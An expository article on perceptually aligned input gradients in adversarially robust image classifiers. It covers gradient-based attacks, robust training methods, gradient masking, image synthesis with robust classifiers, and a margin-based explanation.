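# Perceptually aligned input gradients in adversarially robust classifiers and their explanations

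## Input gradients and robust training

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". If the classifier is a neural network, its input gradient describes how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score of a class. The input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise when displayed as an image, but in networks trained to withstand small changes designed to fool them, it follows the outlines of objects. This property is called perceptually aligned gradients (PAG). The standard methods for training robust networks contain no term that rewards it, and researchers have offered several explanations that do not fully agree.

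### From pixels to gradients

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers $x$. A colour picture in CIFAR-10, a much-used dataset of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns them into one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and predicts the class with the largest logit. A function known as the softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

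$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image whose correct class is $y$ equals

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel of the input while the weights stay fixed. These derivatives make up the input gradient.

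The logit gradient, $\nabla_x z_c$, is the derivative of a single class's logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a class. They reasoned that near a given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient's entries, so a large entry marks a pixel where a small change alters the logit a lot. They preferred logits to softmax probabilities because a class's probability can rise just from lowering the other classes' logits.

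The loss gradient, $\nabla_x L$, brings in all the classes at once. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as a weighted sum of logit gradients:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

The right-hand form follows because the probabilities sum to 1. The loss gradient therefore consists only of differences between the logit gradient of the correct class and those of the other classes. Adding the same function of the image to every logit would change all the logit gradients but leave the loss gradient unchanged.

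The logit gradient and the loss gradient can rank the same pixels differently. For example, suppose a linear classifier for two-pixel images has logits $z_A = 3x_1 - x_2$ and $z_B = x_1 + 2x_2$. At $x = (0.7, 0.4)$ the logits are 1.7 and 1.5, so the classifier predicts A with probability 0.55. The logit gradient of A is $(3, -1)$, so the first pixel appears more important. If A is also the correct class, the loss gradient is $0.45 \times [(1, 2) - (3, -1)]$, or about $(-0.90, 1.35)$. The second pixel now appears more important because it has a larger effect on the difference between the two logits.

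A saliency map is a picture of an input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The resulting grey map shows where the influence lies but not its sign. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues kept the sign in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). For handwritten digits, they drew positive entries in one colour and negative entries in another. For photographs, they clipped values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to the range from 0 to 1. Such rescaling removes the gradient's overall size, so two networks whose gradients differ a thousandfold in size can give identical pictures.

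### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the two-pixel case, moving each pixel by 0.05 in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient changes the image to $(0.65, 0.45)$. The logits become 1.50 and 1.55, and the prediction flips to B.

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, along with an explanation of why it works so well on images. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same size. The contrast between A and B above has weights of average size 2.5. With 3,072 inputs and weights of that size,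 changing each input by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, would shift the contrast by about 30. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error to 99%, though people can still read the digits easily.

Whether a classifier is robust depends on which changes the attacker may make. Researchers call the set of allowed changes the threat model and nearly always choose a ball around the original image. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, every pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which an attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an $\ell_2$ change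 of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Both balls stand in for an ideal threat model. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) write in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that the ideal would contain every change that leaves a human's answer the same, but that nobody can define that set precisely.

One gradient step finds the worst point in the ball only if the network is close to linear there. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps instead:

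1. Start at a random point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ that raises the loss. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the step follows the sign of each entry of the gradient; for an $\ell_2$ ball, it follows the gradient scaled to unit length.
4. If the step has left the ball, project back to the nearest point inside it, and keep all pixel values in their valid range.
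5. Repeat from step 2.

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball this amounts to

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. An untargeted attack, like this one, accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a class in advance and steps so as to lower the loss for that class.

The loss inside the ball has many separate peaks, and PGD could stop at a low one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured, but did not prove, that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone.

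### Three ways to train for robustness

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$, with $S$ the set of allowed perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

For each batch of images, PGD searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss, and the optimizer then updates the weights on the perturbed images. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD could change each value by up to 8 of 255 levels and took seven steps of size 2 during training. A wide network trained this way reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Networks trained on large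 single-step perturbations learned to resist those but remained vulnerable to PGD, while small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

Randomized smoothing gets its robustness by averaging. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, write the smoothed classifier as

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x + \eta)\right],$$

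where $f$ is an ordinary network ending in a softmax and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. Cohen and colleagues use a voting version, in which the prediction is the class that the base network picks most often across noisy copies of the image. If the top class wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, they prove that no change of $\ell_2$ length below

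$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the vote, with $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the base network. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their method certified 49% of predictions as correct within a radius of 0.5. The base network needs only ordinary training on noisy images, with no attacks, which makes smoothing a useful comparison for anyone who wants to separate the effects of robustness from those of adversarial training. Its input gradient is also easy to describe: it is the average of the base network's gradients over the noisy copies.

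The gradient-norm penalty acts on the input gradient directly. Drucker and Le Cun proposed it in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation", since the optimizer has to differentiate a derivative. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived it as a defense. In their version, training minimizes

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_x L(x, y) \right\|_2^2$$

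summed over the training images, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It is a close relative of adversarial training. For a very small $\ell_2$ ball, the worst loss an attacker can reach is approximately $L + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so training against that attacker also means shrinking the gradient. The approximation breaks down for larger balls, where the loss can be flat at the image itself and steep a short distance away.

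### Real robustness and gradient masking

Such a flat spot can mislead an evaluator. An attack such as PGD fails when no adversarial example exists, but it also fails when examples exist and the gradient doesn't lead to them, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some of these defenses used operations that have no derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Using fairly simple methods, such as substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient or averaging over the randomness, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They found no masking in adversarial training.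 The warning signs they list include a random search that finds adversarial examples where PGD found none, and an attack that still fails on some images when it may change them without limit.

The softmax alone can cause masking. Every term in the loss gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the predictions, but it makes these probabilities so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD can't use it to choose its steps. Croce and Hein found one CIFAR-10 defense that had 89.48% accuracy under a PGD-type attack on the cross-entropy loss but 0% under a better attack.

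That better attack was AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four methods. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell by only 3 points, to 44.04%. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public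 leaderboard RobustBench was using AutoAttack to score more than 120 defenses. A model that withstands AutoAttack may still fail against other attacks, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test.

Gradient masking matters for the study of input gradients because it distorts the gradients themselves. Someone who tested a masked network with PGD alone might record it as a robust classifier with meaningless gradients, even though it was never robust.

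### Manifolds, scores and the ideal classifier

Several explanations of PAG also use ideas from geometry and statistics. An image made of 3,072 random pixel values almost always looks like static. Natural images seem to vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and researchers often assume that they lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface in pixel space called the data manifold. The tangent space at a point on the manifold is the set of directions in which a tiny step stays on the manifold. Turning a face slightly or dimming the light would be such a step, while adding grain to the picture would move it off the manifold.

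The score of a distribution with density $p(x)$ is $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable fastest. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ it is $-(x - \mu)/s^2$, an arrow back towards the mean that gets longer with distance. Multiplying the density by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so one can work with it without knowing the density's overall scale. (The "class score" in papers on classifiers is something else, usually a logit.)

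The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one that outputs the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each class given the image. Choosing the most probable class then gives the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of the data distribution. No one can build it for photographs, but its input gradient has a simple form. Bayes' rule gives $p(y \mid x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, and taking logarithms and differentiating removes $p(y)$, which does not depend on the image:

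$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The gradient of the ideal classifier is therefore the score pointing towards more typical images of class $y$ minus the score pointing towards more typical images of any class.

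## What the gradients of robust classifiers look like and can draw

People use the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for two observations about robust classifiers. The input gradient at a single image traces the edges of the object in it. Changing the image along the gradient for many steps also makes features of a chosen class appear. Averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of an image has a similar-looking effect, giving a sharper map, and often comes up in the same discussions, but it doesn't require a robust classifier.

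A gradient may trace the objects in an image without being able to draw new ones, or vice versa. In a linear classifier, the logit gradient of a class is the same list of weights for every image, so it can't follow the edges of any particular picture. But if the weights for the digit 3 happen to form a blurry 3, adding them to a picture of a 7 will draw a 3 over it. Conversely, a gradient can have large entries along an object's outline but with random signs. A saliency map that ignores the signs will then show a clean outline, while following the gradient will only add noise along it.

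### Edges in a single gradient

Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They computed the loss gradient at test images and displayed it with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that matter to a human viewer, while the ordinary networks' gradients had no coherent pattern.

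The perturbations used in training were tiny. On Restricted ImageNet the $\ell_2$ radius was 1, and a change of that size, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by less than one of its 255 brightness levels. Training against these nearly invisible changes was enough to alter the gradient's whole appearance. Clearer gradients may not even require attacks during training, since Tsipras and colleagues note that Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen them with the gradient-norm penalty, on digits and other written characters.

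The effect doesn't require labels either. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) trained a network without labels to turn each CIFAR-10 image into 64 numbers. The objective was to preserve as much information about the image as possible in those numbers, even when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The network had no class score to differentiate, so they took the gradient of this objective instead. The gradient maps were much less noisy and lined up better with the images than those of a network trained for the same purpose without the attacker.

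To check that the attacker had improved robustness, Zhu and colleagues put a small, ordinarily trained classifier on top of each network. It classified 14.1% of attacked images correctly with the robust network and 0.2% with the other. A conventional adversarially trained classifier of similar design reached 40.5%, so the maps had become clearer at a fairly modest level of robustness. An explanation of edge-tracing based only on class labels can't account for this result.

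Researchers made all of these comparisons by looking at pictures. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory. When Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues reviewed the research on robust networks in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), they knew of no formal test of the claim that such networks are closer to human perception. They thought only extensive experiments with human observers could settle the question.

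### Sharper maps from averaging over noise

Ordinary networks can also give fairly clean maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the noise in these networks' gradients comes from fluctuations over very short distances. They tracked the derivative for a single pixel along a straight line from an image to a copy with noise too faint to see (a standard deviation of 0.01). The derivative varied widely, even though the network classified every image along the line correctly.

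If the gradient at one point is that erratic, a local average should be more informative. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to an image $n$ times, computes the logit gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x z_c(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues tried this on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, the averaged maps, also judged by eye, were consistently more coherent than the raw gradients, especially where an object stood against a plain background.

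SmoothGrad, like randomized smoothing, involves an averaged network. Apart from sampling error, a SmoothGrad map is the logit gradient of a different classifier, one that averages the original network's logits over noisy copies of the input. The original network is unchanged, so an attacker can still follow its raw gradient and fool it as easily as before. A clean SmoothGrad map is therefore no evidence that a network is robust.

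Smilkov and colleagues also found that training the network on noisy images sharpened the maps, and that combining this training with averaging gave the most coherent ones. As a next step, they suggested penalizing large partial derivatives during training, which amounts to a gradient-norm penalty. They weren't certain why averaging works. They conjectured that it smooths out rapid fluctuations in the gradient, but allowed that noise might instead affect some textures more than others.

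They also gave practical warnings about saliency maps. A few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless one caps those values, the map can come out almost black. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image before displaying it, which can add crisp edges from the photograph that the gradient doesn't have. Tsipras and colleagues did not multiply by the image, so the edges in their maps can't have arisen this way.

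### Following the gradient into another class

For their second experiment, Tsipras and colleagues started from a test image and used PGD to find the highest loss within some distance of it. They wanted the changes to be visible, so in most cases they allowed a much larger radius than in training. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the radii were:

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$, training | $\ell_\infty$, display | $\ell_2$, training | $\ell_2$, display |
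|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

On Restricted ImageNet, an $\ell_2$ change of length 40 shifts each color value by about 26 brightness levels if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image. For the ordinary networks, the changed image looked like the original with noise on it. For the robust networks, it had salient features of another class, and people could often mistake it for a member of that class, even though the attack was untargeted.

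Tsipras and colleagues then blended each original image with its altered version in varying proportions. The blends changed smoothly from one class to the other and looked plausible throughout. Until then, such transitions had mostly come from generative models, which are trained to produce new images. In one kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. Training a GAN and adversarially training a classifier both involve solving a min-max problem, and Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that this is why the two produce similar transitions. They also considered the images further evidence against gradient masking, since following the gradient eventually leads to images of other classes.

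The gap between the two radii makes the result harder to explain. Training on Restricted ImageNet constrains the network only within a distance of 1 from the training images. The training couldn't have used a radius of 40, because perturbations that large can change what the picture shows. Yet the gradient still pointed in a sensible direction far outside the region covered by training.

### Drawing an image from a blurred seed

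Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned gradient-following into a general method for making images. They adversarially trained a standard ResNet-50 in an $\ell_2$ ball, with almost no tuning. In one demonstration, they took photographs from Restricted ImageNet and ran 500 steps of PGD towards a chosen class, within a radius of 300. This radius barely restricts the changes, because an all-black and an all-white image of this size are only 388 apart. The resulting images resembled the target class.

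Altering a photograph gives only one result per photograph and target, since PGD with a fixed starting point is deterministic. To produce many different images of a class $y$ from scratch, Santurkar and colleagues needed random starting points:

1. Compute the mean $\mu_y$ and the covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the pixel values over the training images of class $y$. For large images, first shrink them by a factor of 4 so that the covariance matrix stays manageable.
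2. Draw a random seed $x_0$ from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$ and enlarge it to full size if necessary.
3. Run PGD from $x_0$ to lower the classifier's loss for class $y$, staying within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the seed.

In symbols, the finished image is

$$x = \underset{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

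The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 runs both took 60 steps. ImageNet used steps of size 1 with $\varepsilon = 40$, and CIFAR-10 used steps of size 0.5 with $\varepsilon = 30$, a radius 60 times the one used in training.

A seed looks like a blurred patch of colour, but the mean and covariance capture which colours are common in the class and how brightness in one part of the picture varies with brightness in another. Some of the finished image's colour and layout therefore comes from the seed. Earlier researchers also drew classes by gradient ascent on ordinary networks, but they had to add priors or penalties to the objective to make the images look natural, whereas with the robust classifier it was enough to raise the class score.

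Santurkar and colleagues measured image quality in two ways. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier's predictions on the generated images are confident and cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of that classifier's internal features on generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's images had an Inception Score of 7.5, against 9.22 for BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time, and 11.2 for real photographs. On ImageNet, their Inception Score was 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, but their FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

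Santurkar and colleagues explain the disagreement between the Inception Score and the FID by noting that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one they were made for. The classifier behind the Inception Score may therefore be very confident about images that a person would find only moderately convincing, so the FID is more informative here.

A poor FID can come from unconvincing images or too little variety, and the score alone can't show which is responsible. Santurkar and colleagues described their samples as diverse and showed randomly selected ones. But a single normal distribution can't represent a class with several distinct groups of images, such as close-ups and distant views, and they expected a mixture of distributions to do better. They also noted that the classifier behind the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so a classifier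 can draw a class recognizably without classifying it very well.

The same procedure can repair damaged pictures. In inpainting, the task is to fill in a missing region. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a random square of 60 by 60 pixels with the picture's average colour and then solved

$$x_I = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y) + \lambda \left\| (x - x') \odot (1 - m) \right\|_2.$$

Here $m$ is 1 inside the damaged square and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. The loss pushes the whole picture towards its class, while the penalty keeps the undamaged part close to the original. The formula needs the class $y$, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged picture. Many of the repairs closely resembled the originals. Others differed from the original but still fitted the rest of the picture, and in some, the filled-in region was plainly wrong.

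For super-resolution, recovering a large picture from a small one, they enlarged the small picture by repeating pixels and used that as the seed. PGD then lowered the loss for the correct class within a radius small enough to preserve the overall structure. The results looked sharper than those of bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images, particularly in the parts that matter for the class. The pixel-by-pixel advantage was slight. On Restricted ImageNet, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, which corresponds to a squared error about 5% lower.

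Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, then followed its gradient to turn images of one animal into the other. This added or removed stripes with an $\ell_2$-robust classifier but failed with an $\ell_\infty$-robust one, apparently because that classifier had learned to treat blue sky as a sign of a horse. Following the gradient can only draw features the classifier uses, and on an easy task those may be in the background. They argued that richer datasets with more classes would force a classifier to learn more about the objects themselves.

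They also maximized individual activations in the network's last hidden layer instead of a class score. Within a selected region, this added features such as grass or sky. Derivatives of class scores are therefore not the only ones that can draw or trace edges.

### Drawing with a smoothed network

So far the classifiers that could draw had all been through adversarial training or, in the case of Ross and Doshi-Velez's digits, a gradient penalty. Kaur and colleagues asked whether the same happens with randomized smoothing, which involves no attack. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise and repeated the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues. To change an image $x_0$ into class $t$, they looked for

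$$x^* = \underset{\|x - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[z_t(x + \eta)\right]$$

with $\varepsilon = 40$. To estimate the expectation, they drew 20 noise samples at every step and averaged the gradients of the logit. This is the SmoothGrad formula with $n = 20$, used for ascent instead of display. (The smoothed classifier itself averages softmax probabilities, but Kaur and colleagues got more convincing pictures with averaged logits than with its cross-entropy loss.)

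An ordinary network produced a grainy version of the starting image, while the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one both produced recognizable features of the target class. The smoothed network also generated images of several ImageNet classes from Gaussian seeds. These resembled their classes but often lacked overall coherence. The picture of a solar dish, for example, showed several overlapping dishes.

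Kaur and colleagues compared noise levels of $\sigma = 0.25$, $0.5$ and $1$. With the least noise, PGD tended to scatter features of the target class across the picture, while with the most it tended to draw a single coherent object. This is likely because noise with $\sigma = 1$, as large as the entire range of pixel values, hides small details, so only large structures can affect the average. Networks with a larger $\sigma$ are also more robust and less accurate. The more robust networks produced better drawings in this experiment, but $\sigma$ also sets the scale of the averaging, so the comparison can't separate the effect of robustness from that of averaging.

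The result makes it unlikely that PAG is a by-product of adversarial training. It is less clear which part of smoothing is responsible, because the main comparison is between a network trained on noisy images, with averaging, and one trained on clean images, without averaging. Smilkov and colleagues had found that training on noisy images and averaging each sharpen saliency maps.

### Refining and guiding other generators

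Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, found the CIFAR-10 images generated by Santurkar and colleagues disappointing in both score and appearance. They asked whether a robust classifier could do better, and gave it the easier task of improving pictures that another generator had already made. Their method runs targeted PGD on a generated picture, with the picture's own class as the target. If the class is unknown, the robust classifier predicts it, after a correction that keeps it from predicting some classes too often. The radius has to be small, or PGD overwrites the original picture. They used an $\ell_2$ ball because an $\ell_\infty$ ball tended to destroy the picture's structure.

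A single robust ResNet-50 improved every CIFAR-10 generator that Ganz and Elad tried. For a simple variational autoencoder, a type of generator known for blurry output, the FID fell from 152.0 to 88.7. For one of the best GANs, it fell from 4.37 to 3.95. The refinement mainly changed edges and textures, and it raised the contrast. Ganz and Elad also showed people 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures, before and after refinement, and asked which looked better. Across 1,038 answers, people chose the refined picture 56% of the time and the original 19% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference. Since they were asked only about looks, some may simply have liked the extra contrast.

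In their most useful experiment for understanding PAG, they compared how well different classifiers refined 50,000 ImageNet pictures from a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The FID was 2.97 before refinement. An ordinary ResNet-50 worsened it to 3.19. A classifier trained on noisy images, which the diffusion model already used as a guide, improved it to 2.77, and the robust classifier improved it to 2.53. This supports the view that a robust classifier's gradient contains information about natural images that an ordinary one's lacks.

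A second comparison, on CIFAR-10 images from an older GAN, is less clear-cut. The original images had an FID of 22.32. Refining them with a non-robust classifier lowered it to 19.71, and classifiers adversarially trained at $\ell_2$ radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 lowered it to 18.79, 16.28 and 15.87. Larger radii gave better results, as one would expect if PAG were responsible. But the non-robust classifier also lowered the FID, so some of the gain apparently doesn't depend on aligned gradients.

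A classifier's gradients can also steer an image while it is being generated. In classifier guidance, each step of a diffusion model adds a multiple of $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t, t)$, where $x_t$ is the still-noisy image at step $t$, to move the image towards class $y$. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the usual classifier with an adversarially trained one. They couldn't use an off-the-shelf robust classifier because guidance requires one that works at every noise level. Instead, they trained a new one by adding noise to each image, attacking the noisy image and stopping the attack as soon as it succeeded. Without that early stop, the combination of noise and attack could make the images too hard for the classifier at the start of training.

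The robust guide's gradients were easier to recognize than those of the ordinary guide, even though that guide had also trained on noisy images. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, Kawar and colleagues reported these scores:

| Measure | No guide | Ordinary guide | Robust guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

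Precision is roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real images' variety that the generator covers. Both guides raised precision and lowered recall, and the robust guide had the larger effect on each. The lower recall shows a loss of diversity that the FID could only suggest for the samples of Santurkar and colleagues. The robust guide improved FID only slightly over the ordinary guide, but human raters clearly preferred its images when they compared pairs made from the same class and random seed.

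*Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) extends Ganz and Elad's refinement method to consistency models, which generate an image in one or a few steps. Other researchers make image generation part of the classifier's own training objective.

Robust gradients can also be used to draw an image from a written description. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. In *CLIPAG* (2023), Ganz and Elad adversarially fine-tuned the part of CLIP that processes images. The original model's gradients looked meaningless, but the fine-tuned model's gradients showed features that matched the text. Changing the pixels to raise the matching score produced images from a description without a generator. Using the robust version in existing systems that combine CLIP with a generator or a drawing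 program also improved their results.

According to *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), the pictures can look good but are often unrealistic, and the method relies heavily on multiview augmentation, which scores many altered views of the picture at every step instead of the picture alone. If the gradient from a single view isn't informative enough to produce a realistic image, CLIP's gradients are only partly aligned. Like SmoothGrad, multiview augmentation averages the gradient over many variations of the same input.

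A more recent application uses a robust network to measure changes to an image while another network does the drawing. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a classifier to decide differently, for instance what would turn this cat into a dog. The obvious method is to look for the smallest change that flips the prediction, but for an ordinary classifier this usually finds an adversarial example, which explains nothing to a person. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argued that the fault lies in how people measure "smallest". They measured the size of a small change $v$ to an image $x$ by its effect on the hidden layers of a robust ResNet-50:

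$$\|v\|_R^2 = \sum_k w_k \left\| J_k(x)\, v \right\|_2^2$$

$J_k(x)$ contains the derivatives of layer $k$'s activations with respect to the pixels, and $w_k$ keeps large layers from dominating the measure. A change that people barely notice should then count as small only if the robust network barely reacts to it, and a change that alters the content should count as large.

The method starts with the original picture and an example of the target class, and connects them with a chain of realistic images generated by StyleGAN. It adjusts the chain to minimize its total length under the robust measure. Then it frees the far end and moves it towards the original, while ensuring that the classifier under study still assigns it to the target class.

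Zaher and colleagues also tried the first stage with other measures. Chains based on pixel differences passed through incoherent blends, and those based on an ordinary ResNet-50 had fading and sudden jumps between classes. With the robust ResNet-50, the transitions were smooth. On pictures of animal faces, the full method had an FID of 8.3, against 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. When they computed the FID with a robust network, the gap widened to 9.1 against 28.3. The second comparison favours a method built on robust features, although they measured distance directly with a different robust network from the one in the method.

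These pictures suggest that the derivatives inside a robust network better track the changes people notice than an ordinary network's do. They don't show that a robust classifier can draw, because StyleGAN supplies the realism. The robust network helped explain ordinary classifiers whose own gradients were not perceptually aligned.

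## Explanation by distance to the decision boundary

A robust classifier keeps its prediction for some distance around an image. The image's margin is the length of the shortest change that flips the prediction. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain edge-tracing gradients by the margin alone. They argued that when the margin is large, the gradient must resemble the image. The argument is exact for a linear classifier and less exact for deep networks.

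### Margin and alignment in a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier sorts images into two classes by the sign of the score $\langle x, w \rangle$, the sum of the pixel values weighted by the entries of $w$. To flip the prediction, a change $e$ must at least cancel the score, so $\langle e, w \rangle$ must be as large as $\langle x, w \rangle$ and have the opposite sign. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\langle e, w \rangle$ can never exceed $\|e\|\,\|w\|$ in size, and it reaches that value only when $e$ is parallel to $w$. The margin is therefore

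$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, w \rangle|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the weights. The weights are also the gradient of the score, so for a given image, the margin grows as image and gradient line up.

For example, the two-pixel image $x = (3, 4)$ has length 5. With weights $(4, 3)$, the score is 24 and the weights have length 5, so the margin is 4.8. With weights $(4, -2)$, the score is 4 and the weights have length 4.47, so the margin is 0.89. The largest possible margin is 5, which the classifier reaches only if the weights are a multiple of the image.

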